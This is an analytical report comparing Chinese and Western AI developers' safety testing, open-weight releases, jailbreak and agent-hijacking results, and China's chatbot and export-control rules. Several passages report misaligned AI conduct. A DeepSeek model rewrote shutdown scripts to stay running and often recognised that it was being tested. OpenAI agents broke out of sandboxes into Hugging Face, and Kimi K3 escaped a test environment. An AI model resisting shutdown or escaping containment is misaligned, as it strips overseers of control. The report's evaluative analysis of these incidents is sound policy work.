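For each danger, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer may release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

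When the laboratory tested recent frontier models in 2025, none crossed a red line. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so those results are out of date. The framework goes further than CnAISDA's call for early warning thresholds because it defines when to stop, but the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba follow it.

Concordia AI has run a platform for monitoring Chinese and Western frontier models since 2025. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with how safely it behaves in tests. In early results, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low risk, while the cyber-attack indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell back. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version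 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. In August the newsletter reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models could explain part of the rise even if safeguards stayed the same, and version 2.0 may also measure risk differently.

In November 2026, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test a model and let it publish the results, though DeepSeek had no obvious need to do so. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee that was agreed beforehand and didn't depend on the outcome. DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings.

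This is a clear advance for a company that had failed the Future of Life Institute's index a few months earlier. However, Concordia AI tested the model through the same kind of interface customers use, so it could not inspect DeepSeek's training or security. The results also appeared on 26 November, about three months after the model became available. An outside test at that stage can help users decide how to run a model, but it comes too late to affect the developer's decision to release it. Paying Concordia AI also creates a possible conflict of interest, even with a fixed fee, because it may want more such work.

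### How well do the safeguards work?

The most detailed foreign tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, because its job includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", but it publishes enough about its methods for others to check much of its work on models anyone can download. It also tests for things other than safety, and found, for instance, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

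In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests using publicly known jailbreak prompts, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's models were also far more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. But the US group included gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, so open weights are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

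Later Chinese models did somewhat better. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and called its safeguards mixed. They did not stop the model from helping to develop cyber attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

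The following month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests. ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used for Astra, measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average those models ran their own code on the target, the most serious result, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

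The other test simulates an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, whereas the two most successful models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results exaggerate what any model could do against a well-run company.

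Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so they did not compare how readily each model would refuse. But the US developers keep those safeguards on for the public. The tests therefore suggest that Kimi K3 had less dangerous abilities than the best US models but was more likely to use the abilities it had.

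Concordia AI reached a similar view of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and V4 Pro's April predecessor, and found its dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might help people solve problems in laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

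The model's safeguards had improved substantially since April but were still weak against jailbreaks that testers adapted to its answers. These jailbreaks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails around the model improved the results by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

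DeepSeek's model also showed more signs of misalignment without the guardrails. It rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 per cent of the relevant tests, compared with 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI warns against reading too much into this, because the model frequently recognised that it was being tested. Western developers' models have not clearly behaved better. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, whereas Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment without trying to attack other companies, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026.

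### Open weights

Open release is the most important difference between Chinese and Western practice because it weakens most of the other safeguards a developer might adopt. DeepSeek, like OpenAI, can filter its own service, watch for abuse and close an attacker's account. But it can't do any of this for a downloaded copy of V4 Pro, and whoever runs that copy on their own machines can leave the guardrails out.

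According to Tech Policy Press, US companies keep even their trailing models closed while China apparently shares its best with everyone, but there are exceptions on both sides. The US model gpt-oss is open, and ByteDance releases only some of its models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes a disagreement within Moonshot, where the research team favoured open weights and the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Open release is partly a business strategy that helps little-known companies win users, and a company may also abandon it for business reasons.

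Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked as many as 100 organisations with AI agents. The hacker used DeepSeek and Kimi models, but also an older version of Claude, so keeping a model closed does not always prevent misuse. Such cases cannot establish whether criminals use open or closed models more. Anthropic can search its own records for abuse and ban the user, but no company has records of what people do with downloaded weights.

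Defenders also use the models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with leading US models, but their guardrails blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot makes the same case for open weights in general, arguing that organisations can use them to inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Guardrails meant to stop criminals can also block their victims, who are more likely to follow the rules.

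### What changed between August and November 2026?

Z.ai was the first large Chinese developer in this period to delay an open release over hacking risks. It presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company wanted to test it further and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. KrASIA reports that verified users could also apply to use the most sensitive functions through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai released the weights two weeks later, on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German AI site (Cornelißen, 2026).

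Z.ai's warning also helped to advertise GLM-5.3. The company reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54 per cent, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well behind the two US models, which scored 78 and 77. Z.ai called the new ability "emergent", but Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Both could be true if the training worked better than Z.ai had planned. Either way, the training contributed to the danger that Z.ai then delayed the release to manage.

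OpenAI took a little under four weeks from its first warning about Astra to the model's release, so a two-week delay is not negligible. The companies differed in what they did afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public it could not control how people changed or used them. Its licence does require some large companies that host the model for others to pass a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). Hackers will ignore this requirement, though it may influence cloud providers.

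Moonshot tried a method better suited to open weights. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed material about cyber attacks from the model's training data and exercises, while keeping general programming. Restoring an ability the model never properly learned takes more work than training away its refusals, because the user has to supply what is missing. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not remove the risk completely.

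The reduction was modest. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the changes. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores. The weakened model still beat its predecessor, so people who download Kimi models got a better hacking tool than they had before.

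Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is close to the marginal-risk reasoning in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. If the frontier includes closed US models such as Astra, Moonshot could release an open model nearly as dangerous as Astra and still meet that aim.

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. Alibaba's decision goes further, since it lets the company monitor and restrict the full model as US developers do. Alibaba's motive is also less clear, because a closed model may simply earn more money. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, which will matter more if it can delay a product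 than if it only advises.

These companies accepted weaker or less widely available products, which is restraint as defined here. This undermines the claim that Chinese developers will never hold anything back. But almost all of the restraint concerns hacking. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do biological harm as well, and the tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro support his concern. The companies' motives are also uncertain. Z.ai acted two months before the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, but the other companies announced their changes after the proposal. Moonshot announced its change only about a week after, so it must have decided to filter its training data well before then.

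None of these steps amounts to pacing, and there was no sign of it in the 16 Chinese launches in September. According to NDTV Profit, a DeepSeek engineer who worked on the V4.1 models rejected Amodei's proposal, saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He sees openness as protection against a few US companies controlling the technology. Someone with that view could support careful testing and still see a slowdown led by those companies as a threat.

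### Practice by practice

The table below compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the main Chinese developers. It leaves out Western companies with weaker safety practices because including them would make the differences look smaller.

| Practice | Top three Western developers | Chinese developers | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety tests | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | Mostly tests of ability; all three graded companies failed risk assessment | Diverged |
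| Outside testing | Some testing before release | CAICT tests, mostly anonymised; DeepSeek paid for a published test after release | Converging, but late in a model's life |
| Safeguards against misuse | Stronger in CAISI's tests | Weak in 2025, somewhat better in 2026 | Diverged, with a narrowing gap |
| Release of models good at hacking | Lasting limits on who may use them | A two-week delay at Z.ai; reduced ability at Moonshot and Tencent | Converging since August 2026 |
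| Model weights | Closed for the strongest models | Usually open for the strongest models; closed for Alibaba's newest | Diverged |
| Pacing | Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Little interest in slowing down | Diverged |
| Safety staff | Named teams and decision-makers | Z.ai has an ethics committee, Alibaba two safety teams and ByteDance a new department | Cannot be judged, because size and power are unclear |
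| Protection of unreleased weights | Promised in frameworks, rarely disclosed in detail | Rarely disclosed | Cannot be judged |

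## What does the Chinese state require of its developers?

A Chinese company has to register a public chatbot with the government before launching it, and most of the required tests concern what the chatbot says. Since 2024 the state has paid more attention to severe risks, such as AI agents that escape human control and software that writes its own attack code. But most of its documents on these risks are guidance or drafts. Its binding rules contain nothing like the Seoul promise to stop developing a model that a company cannot make safe.

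### How a chatbot gets approved

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the CAC treats almost any general-purpose chatbot as such a service.

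A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public applies to the CAC's office in its province. It submits a safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, then pass the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision. A company that only builds an app on another company's registered model can usually go through a simpler local procedure.

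A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, specifies the tests. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including terrorism, pornography and calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

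The start-up needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must put at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every delicate topic. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent acceptable.

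A 90 per cent pass mark may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too low for help with biological weapons, where a single good answer could be enough to cause harm. The 2024 standard urges companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

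The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects applications or how many companies drop a feature to avoid rejection.

### What the procedure leaves out

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model, test it and use it to write code for its own researchers before filing anything. If its agents broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the company might have violated other laws, but it would not have needed the CAC's approval to run the test.

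The Measures regulate services and do not mention open-weight releases. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs a public chatbot on them in China therefore has to register that chatbot, while a user in Brazil does not. Models used abroad still carry some political censorship because developers train it into the weights.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in Tech Policy Press that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He also doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance.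 He thinks a growing cyber threat to China itself is more likely to prompt a clampdown.

The government also gains from open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as a hedge against US chip controls and a way to support Chinese chipmakers and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. It argues that Beijing may eventually sort models into tiers and treat the riskier ones more strictly.

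### From offensive content to loss of control

China's newer documents on severe risks have very different legal force. The table includes the chatbot rules for comparison.

| Document | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Binding regulation |
| Security standard for generative AI | February 2024; national standard since November 2025 | Recommended standard, used to judge filings |
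| AI Safety Governance Framework | 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025, 3.0 in September 2026 | Guidance |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Binding law, but its duties fall mainly on the state |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy, in general terms |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Being drafted | Mandatory once in force |
| AI additions to the export catalogue | October 2026 | Draft, with a registration duty already in force |

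The first AI Safety Governance Framework already said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Many people associate this scenario with Western AI safety researchers. Version 2.0 added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

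So Chinese officials do acknowledge this risk. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The framework is guidance, though, so a company that ignores its warnings does not in itself break the law.

The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is binding, but it mostly describes what the state will do. The state is to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. Regulators can base later rules on the article, but it does not require DeepSeek to run any particular test.

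The May 2026 policy on agents is closer to a set of instructions. The CAC issued it with China's economic planning agency and the industry ministry, and it names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from the damage. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final say. These aims are sensible, but an instruction to improve is hard to enforce without a standard for what is good enough.

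The mandatory standard could provide that measure. Most Chinese technical standards are recommendations, but companies would have to follow this one. Tse said it would be the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety. It could require a developer to show, for instance, that it can shut an agent down within a set time. It could also be a checklist that every company already meets, and nobody can tell which until a text is published.

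On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote the same month that US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Fear of American AI may lead Beijing to regulate its own developers more strictly, but it also gives Beijing a reason to want them to catch up.

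The state's testing still leans towards ordinary harms. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the industry ministry began building a new safety benchmark in July 2026. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2024 standard for chatbots, so the centre may be reusing that list. The plan includes jailbreak attacks, which also matter for serious misuse, but none of the six dimensions is specifically about dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons design, which CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have begun to test.

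### The draft export catalogue

The most specific rules on powerful models come from trade law. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), puts 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

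The proposed bans cover AI that generates malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. MOFCOM said such tools could endanger national security and humanity if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained them. It also proposes to ban exports of high-performance agents for use in those systems, and of models trained on "core data", the most closely guarded class of Chinese data. AI that helps people discover security flaws would need a licence if it meets certain benchmarks, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). This lighter treatment makes sense because defenders need such tools to find flaws before attackers do.

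#### Which models would need a licence?

The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure.

The licence would cover the weights as well as important intermediate versions, source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it or running it faster.

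No Chinese model had passed the first test by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models had passed the second test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai had passed it, though their next ones might.

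The size test catches models that the computing test misses, because Chinese companies save on chips with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token (a word or part of a word). One of the Qwen models, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only about 95 billion are active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Alibaba would therefore have to train this model on about 175 trillion tokens, roughly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, to reach 10²⁶ operations. But a company can avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

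The top-ten test is much vaguer. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its worldwide use, its training efficiency or even its safety. MOFCOM does not specify whose ranking counts, and rankings often disagree. A cheap model well behind the frontier might need a licence because so many people use it, and so might a model that does unusually well on a safety test.

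A separate item covers models trained on "important data", which the CAC defines broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. These models would need a licence too, even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1 per cent important data, provided the company takes precautions and the model does not reproduce it. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain is also exempt.

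MOFCOM also wants to license certain methods of designing AI chips and of linking more than 10,000 of them, as well as software that translates China's minority languages. Many of these items have little to do with preventing an AI disaster. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property, and those on hacking and sensitive data as mainly about state security.

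#### What happens to open-weight models?

The draft treats weights that are already public differently from weights that a company plans to publish. The first fall outside the controls. A new release of a restricted model would count as an export, but the company could get an automatic licence. In Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, MOFCOM describes this as exporting almost as soon as the company has filed. The rule for other ways of reaching foreign customers depends on who would hold the model:

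| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an interface for programmers | No export licence |
| In a small version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As a new open-weight release | Licence, automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

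This makes sense as a way to keep control of technology, but much less as a way to prevent misuse. A foreign hacker who uses a restricted model through an app doesn't need the weights, and the catalogue relies on the developer's own safeguards to prevent that misuse. Open release, which gives up nearly all control, would get almost automatic approval, though the government would at least know about it beforehand and have a chance to object. The automatic licence also covers only restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to publish one of the banned attack tools.

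#### What is already in force?

The public could comment on the draft catalogue until 15 November 2026, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. The automatic licences are part of that proposal, so companies cannot yet count on them.

However, a registration duty has applied since 16 October and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Companies must judge for themselves whether the duty applies, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

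The ministries required registration while the catalogue's new items were still in draft, and ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which they had done this. ChinaTalk suggests that the ministries want better information before deciding what to license. The registration form has a field for exports without a contract, which may be meant for open-weight releases, since these have no buyer.

### Do the rules slow Chinese developers down?

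Chinese developers arguably face tighter legal constraints than American ones. No US law requires OpenAI to get government permission before releasing a chatbot to the public. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, whereas the CAC assesses products against a state standard and can keep them off the market. Beijing also has informal power over its companies that Washington lacks.

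The clearest delay came in 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures. Several launched them soon after the rules took effect. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March and opened it to everyone at the end of August, a longer delay than any pause at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. But Baidu could keep training and improving the model in the meantime, so the delay resembled a late release more than a slowdown in development. Companies were also still waiting for the rules then, so the delay is weak evidence of how long the procedure takes now.

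In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities later used an investment security review to force the companies to undo the sale. ChinaTalk writes that under the new catalogue a similar deal would also need an export licence, even if the start-up had moved to another country. The government acted to keep the technology under Chinese ownership but did not stop Manus from developing it.

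Early experience suggests that the registration duty causes very short delays. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration and the procedures for open release and use abroad within a week of the announcement, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could continue their business "as usual". However, the government had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the account did not identify the models, the destinations or any individual authorisation. The process may also be harder for a small company than it was for these two well-known ones.

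Some observers expect the catalogue to do more damage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, argues that limits on exporting very large models would probably hamper development, because companies are training ever larger ones. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the threshold. But the catalogue would not stop Alibaba from training such a model, selling it in China or offering it abroad through an app. More likely, Alibaba would lose business from foreign customers who insist on running a model on their own servers, and so have less money to develop its next model.

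For now, the draft may encourage companies to rush releases. ChinaTalk points out that because weights that are already public fall outside the controls, a company with a large model almost ready has a reason to publish it before the final catalogue takes effect. This would work against careful testing if companies acted on it. In the weeks after the announcement, however, several large developers became more cautious about open release.

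There is good evidence that the Chinese state has delayed public launches and blocked a foreign takeover, but little evidence that it has slowed the training of more capable models. Since early 2026, government policy has been to bring AI into every industry. Refusals are rarely made public in China, so officials may have stopped projects that outsiders never heard of. But Chinese companies could hardly have kept up September's pace of launches if approval caused serious delays.

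Chinese developers came within months of the US frontier despite years of content rules, which weakens the claim that any safety regulation would make American companies lose their lead. But China's rules mostly affect finished products, so they provide no evidence of what would happen to a country that limited training.

Beijing could go further. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), written before the October draft, describes closed-door talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Keeping those models inside China would make it harder for foreign criminals to obtain them, which would reduce one of the dangers in premise 4. It would not slow the models' development, and Chinese companies and the government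 could still use them.

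## Has Western restraint influenced China?

Premise 2 is that Chinese developers will carry on regardless of what Western developers do. Supporters of restraint hope instead that when one company withholds a dangerous model, others will find it easier to do the same. Western ideas about AI safety have clearly shaped some Chinese documents and institutions. There is much less evidence that a Western company's sacrifice has led a Chinese company to make a similar one. When US executives called for pacing in September 2026, Beijing rejected the idea within days.

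### How caution might spread

Western caution could spread to China in several ways. Chinese officials can copy from foreign policy documents. Chinese researchers can pick up ideas from conferences, joint statements and jobs abroad. Foreign customers can refuse to buy from Chinese companies that don't test their products. Governments can also ask each other for commitments.

But Chinese and Western developers may also act alike for unrelated reasons. Both may find the same danger in their own tests. A Chinese company may be reacting to an incident with its own model, or doing what its regulators want. So when a Chinese company acts some months after an American one, the timing is weak evidence of influence. Unusual shared wording, a link between the people involved, or a Chinese decision-maker who cites the foreign example would be better evidence, because these are less likely to arise independently.

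### The wording of the December 2024 commitments

Some of the wording in the Chinese AI Safety Commitments is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which is evidence of influence. Companies in two countries would be unlikely to arrive at identical wording independently, even if each had decided on its own to have experts attack its models before release. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments before the Chinese ones, and CAICT later referred the Chinese signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

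Chinese regulators' existing priorities help explain why the drafters added promises about data and infrastructure. The drafters left out the promise to stop, so the less demanding parts of the Seoul text spread more easily than the most demanding one.

Even the copied parts are weak evidence that restraint spreads. The Chinese drafters borrowed from a set of promises, and nothing suggests they were responding to a Western company that had given something up to keep those promises.

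### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a better example of influence through people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. In 2023, leading figures in Chinese AI took part in the Bletchley Park summit and signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, organised by the San Francisco-based Center for AI Safety. Their involvement made safety a respectable subject for Chinese policy, though it ranked below economic growth.

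Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. A group of internationally connected Chinese experts responded by creating a Chinese equivalent. They launched it in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, and an English-language article presented it as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

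Foreign influence on CnAISDA is hard to deny, since its founders openly presented it as a counterpart to foreign institutes. But while the British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, CnAISDA, as of June 2025, mainly represented China in international discussions and showed few signs of taking on such tests at home. Some of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but as separate organisations.

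Singer and colleagues think that several of the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, China might have founded CnAISDA without any restraint by Western companies, as long as other governments had institutes and held meetings.

The launch also coincided with Vance's Paris speech against excessive caution, but CnAISDA still presented its revised commitments that July. Chinese interest in AI safety evidently didn't depend on American enthusiasm, although Singer and colleagues name the US institute's uncertain future as one obstacle to cooperation.

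They conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty. CnAISDA supports that conclusion about ideas, but when they wrote, the network had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

### Why did Chinese companies cut back hacking abilities?

Several Chinese developers showed caution between August and November 2026, which comes closer to a real test of Western influence because they gave something up. By then, Anthropic had kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release for months, offering it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Ding and Anderson mention Anthropic's example in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, but their headline points to a different cause, the draft export rules that Beijing published on 16 October.

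Z.ai fits the theory of Western influence best, because it acted before the draft. It gave security partners early access, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights. The name of its "trusted access" programme matches one that OpenAI was already using in July, which is suggestive, though the phrase is fairly obvious. The model's unexpected hacking skills also gave Z.ai its own reason to take these steps.

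The state's influence is easier to see at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba. According to Ding and Anderson, the three companies' recent models are weaker at attack and better at defence, the combination the draft favours. In early November, China's economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards and wanted security measures built in during development.

The timing does not establish why Moonshot filtered its training data. The company must have begun before the draft appeared, but it may have known the draft was coming, because officials had already held private talks with several AI companies. The Indian Express reported Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability, but that aim is consistent with almost any of the explanations.

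Chinese developers also had their own incidents to consider, such as the attacks using DeepSeek's model and Kimi K3's escape from a British test. Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who warned of the danger in November, used to work for OpenAI. His concern may have come partly from his time there, or from seeing what Tencent's models could do.

Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, offers a less flattering explanation. He told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls. A government with that view might want foreigners to have the weaker model while it keeps a stronger one at home. Moonshot has at least one version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts, which it tested against the weaker one, but there is no evidence that it has supplied the stronger version to anyone.

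On balance, state pressure and the growth in hacking ability explain more of the change than Anthropic's example does. None of the Chinese companies is on record citing Mythos Preview as an example to follow, and Chinese officials discussed Mythos and OpenAI's runaway agents as threats. American companies may have influenced Beijing more by building dangerous systems, and losing control of some, than by holding them back.

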